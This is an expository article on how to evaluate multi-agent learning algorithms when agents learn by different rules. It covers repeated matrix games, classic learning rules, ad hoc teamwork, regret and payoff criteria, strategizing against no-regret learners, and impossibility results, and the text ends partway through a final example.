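# Evaluating multi-agent learning algorithms when the agents learn in different ways

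## Learning alongside agents that learn by other rules

Multi-agent learning, a field on the border of artificial intelligence and game theory, studies what happens when several agents act in the same environment and each changes its behaviour with experience. The agents may be trading programs, robots or players in a computer game. An agent's learning algorithm, or learning rule, is the procedure it uses to adjust its behaviour based on what it observes during play.

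To evaluate a learning algorithm, a researcher has to choose which other agents to test it with. The usual choice is self-play, where every agent runs a copy of the same algorithm. Outside the laboratory, agents that interact often learn in different ways. For example, different firms write their own trading programs for the same market, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) cites such markets as a place where different learning algorithms interact. A group of agents that use different learning algorithms is a mixed group. The focal agent is the one whose algorithm is being tested, and every other agent is a co-player, whether or not its interests agree with the focal agent's.

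### One table, two players

Much of the theory and many of the experiments use repeated matrix games, in which agents play the same payoff table every round. The table lists the payoffs for every combination of actions. The agents choose their actions simultaneously and receive the payoffs in the matching cell. The table below comes from Shoham, Powers and Grenager's *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006). The focal agent picks the row, the co-player picks the column, and the focal agent's payoff is listed first in each cell.

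| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

A strategy is a probability distribution over an agent's actions. It is pure if it assigns all the probability to one action and mixed otherwise. A best response is the behaviour that earns the most against a given co-player. Suppose the co-player plays Left with probability q. The focal agent expects 3 − 2q from Up and 4 − 2q from Down, so within a single round Down is its best response for every q. The co-player's best response, however, depends on the probability p that the focal agent plays Up. The co-player expects 1 − p from Left and 2p from Right, so its best response is Right when p is above one third and Left when p is below.

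A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only one in this table is Down and Left, which pays 2 and 1. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Down and Left is not Pareto-optimal, because Up and Right pays both agents more. Up and Right is Pareto-optimal, and so is Down and Right, because it pays the focal agent 4, more than any other outcome does.

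When the game is repeated, an agent can follow a policy, which is a rule that turns the history of play into a strategy for the next round. If the focal agent plays Down every time, an attentive co-player settles on Left and the focal agent earns 2. If it keeps playing Up, which looked like the inferior action, the same co-player settles on Right and the focal agent earns 3. Shoham and colleagues conclude that "one cannot separate learning from teaching" when several agents are involved.

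Shoham and colleagues are also wary of treating the equilibrium as advice on how to play. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent and so won't win a tournament. Half in jest, they cite a 2005 championship in Toronto with 495 entrants, where the winner claimed to read the competitors' minds. They do expect two players to drift towards the equilibrium if they repeat such a simple game for long enough.

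### Why the target moves

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, was developed around a single agent in a stationary environment, where the odds of each outcome stay the same over time. The standard example is a row of slot machines. The agent tries each machine, averages what it pays, and eventually sticks with the best. This works because the odds are fixed, so past payouts help predict future ones.

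When a co-player learns, the focal agent's environment becomes non-stationary. Albrecht and colleagues write a learning step as L(D, π), where the algorithm L turns the data D and the current policy π into the next policy. The co-player is part of the focal agent's environment, so each learning step it takes changes the odds of what follows the focal agent's actions. Because D includes the focal agent's own past actions, these odds change partly in response to what the focal agent did, including the experiments it ran to measure them.

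*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem in terms of best responses. An agent's best policy depends on the other agents' policies, so it changes when those policies change. The survey's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two agents can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns an agent a higher reward in any single round, yet both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Against a co-player that cooperates at random a quarter of the time, an agent can learn to always defect, which is optimal. If the co-player then switches to tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's previous action, always defecting is no longer optimal.

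The table of Ups and Downs shows that no single policy is optimal against every co-player. If the co-player always plays Right, the focal agent should always play Down and earn 4 per round. If the co-player always plays the best response to the focal agent's last action, playing Down every round earns 2 per round, alternating averages 2.5, and playing Up every round earns 3, the most possible. If the co-player instead responds to the focal agent's whole record, it plays Right as long as Up makes up more than a third of that record. The focal agent then does best by playing Up in just over a third of the rounds and Down in the rest, for an average close to 3.67. Each of these three policies is suboptimal against the other two co-players.

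The obvious remedy is to identify the co-player first, but the actions that identify it can lead to large losses. Albrecht and colleagues work through a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which each agent loses 1 per round under mutual cooperation and 3 under mutual defection, and a lone defector loses nothing. The focal agent thinks its co-player is equally likely to be Coop, which always cooperates, or Grim, which cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. If the focal agent cooperates throughout, it loses 10 and learns nothing about the co-player's type. Defecting in the first round reveals the type. The focal agent can then keep defecting against Coop and lose nothing, but against Grim it loses 27 over the game. The expected loss from defecting first is therefore 13.5, so the focal agent does better to cooperate throughout and never learn which type it faces.

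Convergence is also harder to prove when several agents learn, because the usual conditions under which a single reinforcement learner converges are no longer enough. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the existing convergence results for several learners hold only in restricted classes of games and mostly for specific algorithms.

### Seven learning rules

A few older learning rules recur throughout the literature on mixed groups. In the formulas below, a is the learning agent's action, b is its co-player's action, and u(a, b) is the learning agent's payoff. If there are several co-players, b is the combination of their actions.

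Fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, rests on counting. The agent keeps a count C(b) of how often the co-player has chosen each action, takes the relative frequencies for the co-player's strategy, and plays the best response:

P(b) = C(b) / (total count); choose the a with the largest Σ P(b) · u(a, b), summing over b.

If the co-player has so far played rock, scissors, paper, rock, paper, an agent using fictitious play predicts 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors for the next move. This is sound when the co-player has one fixed strategy. In the example above, the co-player that responded to the whole record was using fictitious play. The focal agent could score 3.67 against it because move frequencies don't show whether an opponent is following a plan.

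Q-learning leaves the co-player out altogether. In its simplest form the agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each of its own actions pays, and after each round it moves the estimate for the action just played a fraction α of the way towards the reward r:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · (r − Q(a)).

A Q-learner mostly plays the action with the highest estimated value, Q, and occasionally tries another. In games with several states, Q also depends on the state, and the learner adds a term for the value of the next state to the reward. Early rounds can strongly affect which action a Q-learner settles on. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with the stag hunt. Hunting stag pays 4 if both agents do it and 0 to an agent that does it alone; hunting hare pays 3 if the other agent hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. While the co-player still picks at random, stag averages 2 and hare 2.5, so two Q-learners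 can settle on hare even though each would earn more if both hunted stag.

Joint action learning (JAL) is due to Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. The agent keeps an estimate Q(a, b) for every combination of actions, updates it as in Q-learning, and weights the estimates by the frequencies of fictitious play:

V(a) = Σ P(b) · Q(a, b), summing over b.

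It then favours actions with a high V(a). This is roughly fictitious play for an agent that must learn the payoffs as it plays. In a game with a reward of 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, Claus and Boutilier found that pairs of joint action learners coordinated only somewhat better than pairs of plain Q-learners, despite their extra information, because V(a) comes out much the same as the Q(a) that Q-learners learn directly.

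Conditional joint action learning (CJAL), by Banerjee and Sen, changes one term. The agent counts the co-player's actions separately for each action of its own, and replaces P(b) with P(b | a):

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) · Q(a, b), summing over b.

JAL and CJAL can prefer different actions after the same history. Suppose that in the table above the co-player has played Right in 90% of the rounds in which the agent played Up, and in 10% of those in which it played Down. JAL merges these figures into one frequency and prefers Down, whatever that frequency is. CJAL values Up at 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 1 = 2.8 and Down at 0.1 · 4 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.2, so it prefers Up. The two agents move simultaneously, so the co-player cannot be responding to the current action, but the conditional frequencies can still reflect its responses to long runs of the same action.

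WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast with policy hill-climbing", comes from Bowling and Veloso. It learns Q(a) as above but also stores a mixed strategy π, and after each round it shifts a little probability δ towards the action with the highest Q. The size of the step depends on how things are going:

δ = δ(win) if Σ π(a) · Q(a) > Σ π̄(a) · Q(a), otherwise δ = δ(lose), with δ(lose) > δ(win).

Here π̄ is the average of the agent's past strategies. The agent changes its strategy slowly when it is doing better than this average strategy would, and quickly when it is doing worse. The rule was designed to make two copies converge when they play each other, and in rock-paper-scissors their strategies spiral in to equal probabilities. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that the convergence guarantee no longer holds when the co-player uses a different rule.

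Regret matching, in the version by Hart and Mas-Colell, looks backwards. For each action the agent adds up how much more it would have earned by playing that action in every past round k, with the co-player's recorded actions unchanged:

R(a) = Σ [u(a, b at k) − u(a at k, b at k)], summing over past rounds k.

It then plays each action with probability proportional to R(a), counting negative values as zero. The largest R(a) is the agent's external regret. Leaving the recorded actions unchanged matters a great deal when the co-player's actions depend on the agent's. An agent that has been playing Up against Right earns 3 a round. Each round adds one point of regret for not having played Down, so the rule moves the agent to Down. The sum ignores that the co-player was playing Right because the agent kept playing Up.

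Nash Q-learning, by Hu and Wellman, keeps a separate table of estimates for every agent in the game, co-players included. With j for the agent and r(j) for its reward, the update in a repeated matrix game is

Q(j, a, b) ← Q(j, a, b) + α · (r(j) − Q(j, a, b)).

The agent treats its tables of estimates as the game, computes a Nash equilibrium and plays its own part in it. In games with several states, the update also uses the equilibrium value of the next state. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, stress that the agent plays this way whatever its co-players actually do. The rule's convergence proof requires every table of estimates produced during learning to have a very special form, which Albrecht and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. If a game has several equilibria, the agents must also all choose the same one, and nothing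 ensures this in a mixed group.

The rules differ in what they need to see, and this decides where one can use them at all.

| Learning rule | Own reward | Co-players' actions | Co-players' rewards | Own payoff table in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | no | yes | no | yes |
| Q-learning | yes | no | no | no |
| JAL and CJAL | yes | yes | no | no |
| WoLF-PHC | yes | no | no | no |
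| Regret matching | no | yes | no | yes |
| Nash Q-learning | yes | yes | yes | no |

A rule that observes more does not necessarily model its co-player better. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning rules by how they handle change in other agents. They put fictitious play, Q-learning and JAL under "ignore", because all three suit a co-player with a fixed strategy. They put WoLF-PHC under "forget", because it keeps overwriting old experience with new. They group Nash Q-learning with the rules that prepare for one particular kind of co-player, in its case an equilibrium player. None of the seven rules models the co-player as a learner.

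### Who sits in the other seats

A test is defined by whether the co-players run the focal agent's algorithm or another one, and whether they are fixed or still learning during the test.

| | Co-players fixed | Co-players still learning |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm | Agents train together, learning stops, and the finished policies play one another | Copies learn side by side |
| Another algorithm | The focal agent meets finished policies from elsewhere | The focal agent meets agents that are adapting by other rules |

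Most early work studied copies of the same algorithm learning together. In 2006, Shoham and colleagues asked whether this was for technical convenience or because learning among different procedures was somehow less relevant. Convenience seems to be a good part of the reason. Albrecht and colleagues describe a shared learning rule as a standard simplifying assumption in game theory that limits non-stationarity, which can get worse when agents in the same game use different rules. But a proof that two copies of an algorithm reach an equilibrium doesn't guarantee anything about how either would perform alongside different algorithms.

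Even when co-players are fixed, the ranking of two algorithms can depend on which co-player they face, so testing against only one can mislead. In 1994 Littman trained ordinary Q-learning and minimax Q-learning, which optimizes against the worst possible opponent, on a small soccer game for two agents. After a million steps of training, he froze the policies and tested them against several opponents. Against a hand-built opponent, Q-learning won 76.3% of its games and minimax Q-learning won 53.7%. Against an opponent trained specifically to beat the policy being tested, Q-learning won none and minimax Q-learning won 37.5%.

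Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) turned tests with unfamiliar partners into a research programme in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They challenged the field to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute. The teammates all share one goal, but they have no prior agreement on how to coordinate. This kind of cooperation is called ad hoc teamwork, and the paper illustrates it with a handful of strangers, without a common language, who rush to help an injured cyclist.

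The challenge rules out the usual forms of prior agreement. Stone (2010), in the slides for *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, lists them: people practise together, and robots get shared coordination languages, protocols or a "locker room agreement". None of these is possible in the challenge, because different groups wrote the agents at different times without knowing that the agents would ever meet. The designer also can't improve the teammates, which may be old systems that nobody can alter any more. The designer therefore controls a single agent, which has to work with the others as they are.

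Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to keep score. Draw a task, and draw a team of at least two agents that can do it to a minimum standard. Remove one member at random and put the first candidate in the empty place, then do the same with the second candidate. Whichever has the higher total after many draws is the better ad hoc team player, for that range of tasks and that pool of teammates. The candidates may know the pool, but not whom they will meet from it. The verdict is relative to the pool, which makes the choice of pool a large part of the experiment. (The word "heterogeneous" needs care in this literature: Stone and colleagues, like many others, apply it to agents with different sensors and abilities, whereas the members of a mixed group may have identical bodies and roles and differ only in how they learn.)

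The paper that posed the challenge allowed for teammates that learn. It noted that an agent can learn a fixed teammate's strategy and play the best response, but that an adaptive teammate makes even the simplest game complicated to analyse. It correctly predicted that first attempts would narrow the problem.

The distinction between fixed and learning agents is less clear than the two columns suggest. In one of the earliest studies, Stone and Kraus pair a knowledgeable focal agent with a teammate that always pulls the slot-machine lever with the best average so far. The teammate's rule never changes and the focal agent knows it, but the teammate is still learning about the levers, and the focal agent may do well to pull a worse lever to inform it. *An Analysis Framework for Ad Hoc Teamwork Tasks* (Barrett and Stone, 2012) measures how much a teammate reacts, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing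 its next action after each action the focal agent might take. In a game where two agents try to match actions, a teammate that always plays the first action scores 0. One that repeats the focal agent's last action scores 1, and one that does so nine times in ten, and otherwise plays the first action, scores 0.758. Because the measure covers only one step ahead, it registers a teammate that reacts by a set rule but can miss one that changes slowly over hundreds of rounds.

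In 2012, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy observed that researchers had tested most multi-agent learning algorithms in groups of identical agents that knew in advance they were identical, and virtually all ad hoc team algorithms with teammates whose behaviour was fixed. Co-players that use a different algorithm and are still learning had received much less attention, although Shoham and colleagues reported that they always tested their own algorithms against the leading contenders on a broad range of games. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested how JAL, CJAL, WoLF-PHC, regret matching and Nash Q-learning performed when learning alongside one another, and found no clear winner. All five had originally been developed for groups of identical agents. In 2024, Albrecht and colleagues still knew of no comparable study for algorithms based on deep learning.

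## Criteria for a good learning algorithm when co-players are unknown

No single policy is a best response to every co-player, so researchers have proposed weaker guarantees for an agent whose co-players are unknown. Some concern the agent's long-run behavior and others concern its reward. They also differ in how strong they are when a co-player uses a different learning rule.

### Convergence and best response

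Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, credit Bowling and Veloso with the first formal requirements in artificial intelligence for a multi-agent learning algorithm. The first requirement is that if the co-players settle on stationary strategies, which draw every action from the same distribution whatever has happened before, the learner must settle on a best response to them. The second is that the learner must always settle on a stationary strategy itself. No algorithm can meet both requirements against every possible co-player, so Bowling and Veloso required the learner to converge only in self-play, when it plays against copies of itself. If two copies settle on best responses to each other, they are at a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

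Bowling and Veloso proved that WoLF-IGA, an idealised relative of WoLF-PHC, meets both requirements for two players with two actions each. Their proof assumes that the learner sees the co-player's probabilities, not just its actions, and adjusts its own strategy in infinitesimal steps. Conitzer and Sandholm removed all of these restrictions with AWESOME ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium"). It meets both requirements in every repeated matrix game, provided that the agent knows the payoffs, can compute a Nash equilibrium and sees the others' actions.

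An AWESOME agent computes an equilibrium before the game and starts by playing its own part in it. After each epoch, a fixed block of rounds, it compares how often every player chose each action with the equilibrium strategies. If any frequency is off by more than a threshold, the agent rejects the hypothesis that everyone is playing the equilibrium. It then picks an action at random and keeps playing it until another would have done significantly better against the latest epoch's play. From then on, it tests whether everyone is at least stationary by comparing each player's frequencies in consecutive epochs. If they differ too much, it discards its history and returns to the equilibrium. It also applies this test to its own actions, so that AWESOME agents in the same game restart together.

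With constant thresholds and epoch lengths, the agent would keep restarting forever, because a player that really uses a mixed strategy occasionally produces unusual frequencies. The agent would also miss any deviation smaller than the threshold. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore shrink the thresholds over time and lengthen the epochs quickly enough that a true hypothesis has a positive probability of never being rejected. In self-play, all copies must compute the same equilibrium beforehand. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this natural for agents that share an algorithm, but agents from different designers might not compute the same one.

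Conitzer and Sandholm call the two properties minimal, meaning that an algorithm lacking either one would be unsatisfactory. The prisoner's dilemma makes this hard to accept. In Powers and Shoham's version, mutual cooperation pays each agent 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other agent gets 0. Two agents that play tit-for-tat earn 3 each per round but fail the convergence requirement, because the only equilibrium of the one-round game is mutual defection.

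The game of Chicken raises a similar problem. Each agent can dare or yield. Both get 0 if both dare and 2 if both yield. If only one dares, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Agents that take turns daring average 2.5 each, whereas two copies of one stationary strategy average at most about 2.08. Conitzer and Sandholm knew that repeated games have equilibria such as turn-taking, but they preferred the equilibria of the one-round game because these always exist, are simple, and do not depend on how agents weigh future payoffs.

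Shoham and colleagues trace much of the confusion to researchers pursuing different aims without saying so. Judging a learning rule by whether it reaches an equilibrium is reasonable if the aim is to compute one. But when the aim is to design a single agent that earns a high reward among independent agents, they write that "convergence to an equilibrium is not a goal in and of itself". The designer must instead judge the agent by its payoffs, and say which co-players it should do well against.

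The two requirements are especially weak for mixed groups. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) observe in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* that the requirements guarantee nothing if even one co-player uses a non-stationary strategy, or if some co-players are copies of the agent and the rest are stationary. The requirements also apply only in the limit, so an agent can lose for any finite number of rounds and still meet them.

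### Three requirements on payoffs

Powers and Shoham proposed requirements on the agent's average payoff, with a deadline. For any margin ε and any failure probability δ, there must be a number of rounds T₀ after which the agent does all of the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Targeted optimality: against any co-player from a chosen target class, it averages at least V(BR) − ε, where V(BR) is what a best response to that co-player would earn.
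- Compatibility: in self-play, it averages at least V(self) − ε. To find V(self), discard every Nash equilibrium that another one Pareto-dominates, meaning that some player does better in the other and none does worse. V(self) is the agent's lowest payoff in those that remain.
- Safety: against any co-player at all, it averages at least V(sec) − ε, where V(sec) is its security level, the average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

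T₀ may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes and the largest difference between payoffs.

Their own algorithm, MetaStrategy or Meta for short, takes stationary co-players as its target class. It combines a version of fictitious play, a maximin strategy that guarantees the security level, and a strategy called BullyMixed. BullyMixed commits to whichever mixed strategy earns the most when the co-player plays a best response to it. Meta proceeds as follows:

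1. Play BullyMixed for a set number of rounds.
2. Continue for a second period. Whenever BullyMixed has recently earned less than it should, switch with some probability to a best response to the co-player's record.
3. Choose a strategy for the rest of the game. If the co-player's action frequencies were nearly the same at the start and end of the test, treat it as stationary and play the best response to its record. Otherwise keep BullyMixed if it is still in use and earning what it should. If neither applies, play the best response to the most recent rounds, and recompute it every round.
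4. Whenever the average payoff falls too far below the security level, play the maximin strategy for a while.

The random switch in step 2 allows two copies to coordinate. In Chicken, BullyMixed always dares, because the best response to daring is to yield. Two copies therefore begin by daring and earn 0 each. If one switches before the other, it yields and earns 1, while the other earns 4 and gains nothing by switching. This is an equilibrium, and the yielding copy's payoff of 1 equals V(self) in this game.

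Powers and Shoham state a theorem that Meta meets all three requirements with T₀ proportional to (b/ε)³ · 1/δ, where b is the largest difference between payoffs. Halving the margin ε takes eight times as many rounds. They left out the proof because of its length. They also ran a tournament, in which Meta earned more than its rivals against every co-player except itself.

The three requirements leave a large gap because a co-player that learns by another rule is usually neither a copy of the agent nor a member of the target class, so only the safety requirement applies. In the game of Ups and Downs, the focal agent's security level is 2, because Down always gives a payoff of at least 2. An agent that always plays Down is therefore safe, even against a learner that would let the agent get 3 by always playing Up.

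One response is to enlarge the target class. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, extended it to co-players whose actions depend on the last k rounds, such as tit-for-tat. The training period then depends on |A|^k/λ, where |A| is the number of combinations of the two players' actions and λ is the lowest probability the co-player gives any action (or 1, if it responds only to the focal agent's actions). With two actions each and a memory of ten rounds, |A|^k is 4^10, or more than a million. A co-player like Grim causes a further difficulty, because the agent must defect to identify it, and Grim then defects in every later round. Powers and Shoham suggest either excluding such co-players or comparing the agent only with the best average still attainable after the exploration. Fictitious play remains outside the class, because it responds to the entire history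 of play.

Powers and colleagues also extended the requirements to larger groups, calling the result guarded optimality. They divide the players into copies of the algorithm, members of the target class and everyone else. After an initial period of experimentation, the copies' payoffs must be within ε of Pareto-optimal among those they can enforce, even if everyone else colludes against them. For two players, this amounts to the original three requirements, except that the outcome of self-play must be Pareto-optimal in the whole game, not just among its equilibria.

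Guarded optimality covers a group that mixes copies of the algorithm, stationary agents and unknown learners. But the first algorithm that Powers and colleagues built for it relies on a signal, in which each copy repeats one action for a set number of rounds and then another. A stationary agent is very unlikely to do this by chance. Ad hoc teamwork rules out this kind of prior agreement, and an agent that doesn't know the signal can't coordinate with the copies, even if it is willing to cooperate.

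In *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) describe most such algorithms as "propose, then adapt". The agent first tries a joint solution that its copies would accept, then adapts if the co-player turns out not to be a copy. DiGiovanni and Zell warn that copies playing each other may lose a lot before they coordinate, and they found almost no guarantees that limit these losses.

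### Two kinds of regret

A target class requires a guess about the co-player. Regret avoids the guess by comparing what the agent earned with what it could have earned against the co-player it actually met. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, set two versions side by side. External regret, the measure behind regret matching, leaves the co-player's recorded actions as they were. Adaptive regret lets the co-player respond to the alternative strategy from the first round. It is

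max over e of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ),

where e ranges over a list of fixed strategies, π is the focal agent's algorithm, φ is the co-player's, and V is the focal agent's long-run average payoff when the two play each other.

In the game of Ups and Downs, the two measures can favour opposite policies. The table shows three policies against a co-player that uses fictitious play. Both regrets are long-run averages per round, with always playing Up and always playing Down as the alternatives.

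| Focal agent's policy | Earns | External regret | Adaptive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Down | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Up | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Up in just over a third of rounds | about 3.67 | about 0.33 | about −0.67 |

The policy that earns the least has the lowest external regret. Adaptive regret ranks the policies by what they earn, as it always does when they all face the same co-player and are compared with the same alternatives. The amount of adaptive regret still depends on which alternatives are included. If they include mixed strategies, always playing Up has an adaptive regret of about 0.67.

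A no-regret learner's average external regret tends to zero or below, whatever the other players do. Fudenberg and Levine called this universal consistency, and it implies safety. But it rules out some good behaviour. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which two tit-for-tat players get an average payoff of 0.6. Their external regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because each would have earned more by defecting against the partner's recorded cooperation. Two no-regret learners end up defecting and get an average payoff of 0.2.

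A researcher can compute external regret from the record of a single game, but computing adaptive regret requires knowing the co-player's algorithm or being able to rerun it. An agent trying to keep adaptive regret low has a harder task, because it can try only one strategy at a time and the co-player may remember every trial.

For this reason, work on the closely related policy regret often limits the co-player's memory. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the co-player responds only to the focal agent's last m policies, so its response stops changing once the focal agent has repeated one policy m times. Liu and colleagues show that when both the co-player's strategy and the alternative can change over time, regret grows linearly in the worst case unless there are limits on how much the alternative changes and how much both sides remember. Loftin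 and Oliehoek prove that in some games no algorithm can eliminate adaptive regret against every learning partner.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, 2018) examines whether an agent can keep both external regret and policy regret low. In some settings it cannot, because any sequence of play that does well on one measure does badly on the other. But when the co-player is self-interested and also uses a suitable algorithm, every sequence of play with no external regret also has no policy regret. Liu and colleagues point out that this work compares the agent only with constant actions and assumes that co-players are insensitive to recent history. Tit-for-tat violates that assumption because it responds only to the previous round.

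### How a planner exploits a no-regret learner

Suppose one agent knows that the other is a no-regret learner and plans accordingly. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) measure the planner's success against the Stackelberg value. This is the most the planner can earn in a single round by announcing a mixed strategy to which the learner then plays a best response, with ties resolved in the planner's favour. The Stackelberg value is at least as high as the planner's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

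Deng and colleagues prove that the planner can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner, as long as the learner has no weakly dominated action (one that some alternative always matches or beats). The planner slightly adjusts its Stackelberg strategy so that the desired reply is strictly best for the learner. Any other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can deviate in only a negligible share of rounds.

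The focal agent that plays Up in just over a third of rounds is teaching the column player in this way, and its Stackelberg value is 3.67. The column player earns about 0.67, which is its security level and less than the 1 it earns at the equilibrium of Down and Left. If the focal agent always plays Up instead, it earns 3 and the column player earns 2. Teaching a learner can therefore benefit both agents or only the teacher.

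Deng and colleagues also found that the planner cannot beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round if the payoffs always add up to the same total, the learner has only two actions, or the learner has no swap regret. Swap regret measures, separately for each action, how much the learner would have gained by replacing that action with another in every round it was played. Having no swap regret is therefore a stronger property than having no external regret.

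Without such a condition, the planner can sometimes earn much more. Many popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. The table shows Deng and colleagues' example of a game in which the planner can exploit this. The planner picks the row, and 0.1 stands for a constant that Deng and colleagues make smaller for longer games.

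| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The planner profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if the planner commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle.

Now suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, and, for simplicity, that the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. During the first half the learner plays Left, and the totals reach 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. After the switch to Bottom, Left's total falls by 1 per round and drops below Right's after 50 rounds. Middle's total rises by 1 per round but takes the entire second half to catch up. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds. The planner gets 2 in each of those rounds, so it averages about 0.9 per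 round over all 1,000.

The learner's total payoff is about 0, and no fixed action would have earned it more, so its external regret is about zero. But in each round when it played Right, Middle would have given it 1, so its swap regret is about 450. An evaluation that reported only external regret would not show the exploitation.

With several learners, the planner's guarantee is weaker. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the planner earns less than the Stackelberg value. The planner can still secure a correlated version of that value, which allows the learners' responses to be correlated.

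*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) contrasts general games, where planners have obtained a surplus proportional to the number of rounds T, with zero-sum games, where the known surplus is of order √T, so the surplus per round approaches zero as T grows. In 2025, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved that near-optimal planning against multiplicative weights, a standard mean-based algorithm, is computationally hard in general games.

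*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to a broad class of mean-based learners. Unless P = NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no polynomial-time planner can guarantee a total payoff within cT of that of the best sequence of actions, even if it knows the learner's rule and both payoff tables. In zero-sum games, however, the planner gets close to the optimum just by playing a best response to the learner's current strategy each round.

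The hardness result gives a learner limited protection because it concerns the worst case over games whose size can grow with T. A planner can still exploit a learner in a small game like the one above. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random perturbations of the payoffs make planning easier. Not knowing the learner's payoffs may be a bigger obstacle for the planner. They cite work by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli on games in which a planner needs exponentially many rounds to find its Stackelberg strategy against mean-based learners, but only polynomially many against no-swap-regret learners.

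### The choice of algorithm as a move in a game

If others can profit from knowing an agent's algorithm, the agent's designer has to choose that algorithm strategically. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) see no reason to expect different designers to choose the same learning algorithm, except in cooperative systems. They treat each designer's choice as a move in a game against the others. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither designer can gain by switching alone, whatever the payoff table is.

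An efficient learning equilibrium adds time limits. For any ε and δ, there must be a number of rounds T, polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of actions k, after which each agent's average payoff is at least its payoff in some Nash equilibrium minus ε. If one agent deviates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its average payoff T rounds later must be at most ε above what it would have earned by complying.

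Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the agents can see each other's actions and payoffs, even if they do not know the payoff table at first. In their construction, the row agent plays each of its k actions k times while the column agent cycles through all of its own. After k² rounds, both agents have seen the whole table. They then compute a Nash equilibrium, using a shared rule to choose one if there are several, and play it from then on.

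If one agent departs from this script, the other plays to minimise the deviator's payoff. It assumes the lowest possible value for any of the deviator's payoffs it does not yet know. When an assumption is wrong, it learns the true payoff and adjusts, so the punishment takes effect within polynomial time.

An efficient learning equilibrium may not exist if the agents cannot see each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe two games that look identical to the row agent. In the first, the only equilibrium is for both agents to play their second action, which pays the column agent 500. In the second, it is for both to play their first action, which pays the column agent 9. If the column agent is in the second game but behaves as if it were in the first, the row agent can't tell the difference and has to play its second action, so the column agent earns 10 instead of 9.

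Learning equilibrium also conflicts with safety, as Powers and colleagues show with Chicken. A safe agent must average about 1 against any co-player, so it has to yield to one that always dares. The best reply to a safe agent is therefore to always dare, which earns 4. Two agents cannot both earn 4, so two safe algorithms cannot form a learning equilibrium. Brafman and Tennenholtz's construction avoids the problem by giving up safety. To punish an agent that always dares, the other agent must also dare, which earns it 0.

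The punishment also makes the construction a poor fit for mixed groups. A Q-learner without the script will almost certainly depart from it during the first k² rounds. The other agent will then try to minimise the Q-learner's payoff for the rest of the game, even if both could have earned more by adapting to each other.

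## Proofs that no algorithm can succeed with every learning co-player

The guarantees above either assume something about the co-player or ensure little more than the security level. Loftin and Oliehoek asked whether an agent can do better with an unknown co-player that is willing to cooperate. Their setting favors the focal agent, which knows the payoff table and plays a game that never ends. Only the long-run average counts, so even a million bad rounds at the start do not affect the result. The agent succeeds if it has no adaptive regret, meaning that no fixed strategy would have earned more.

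### A first move with permanent consequences

The first example shows why success is impossible with some co-players. The table lists the focal agent's payoffs. The focal agent picks the row and the co-player picks the column.

| | A | B | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The co-player is one of two types. The first plays A as long as the focal agent does, but switches to Safe forever if the focal agent ever plays B. The second does the same with A and B swapped. The focal agent earns 2 per round by always playing A against the first type, or by always playing B against the second.

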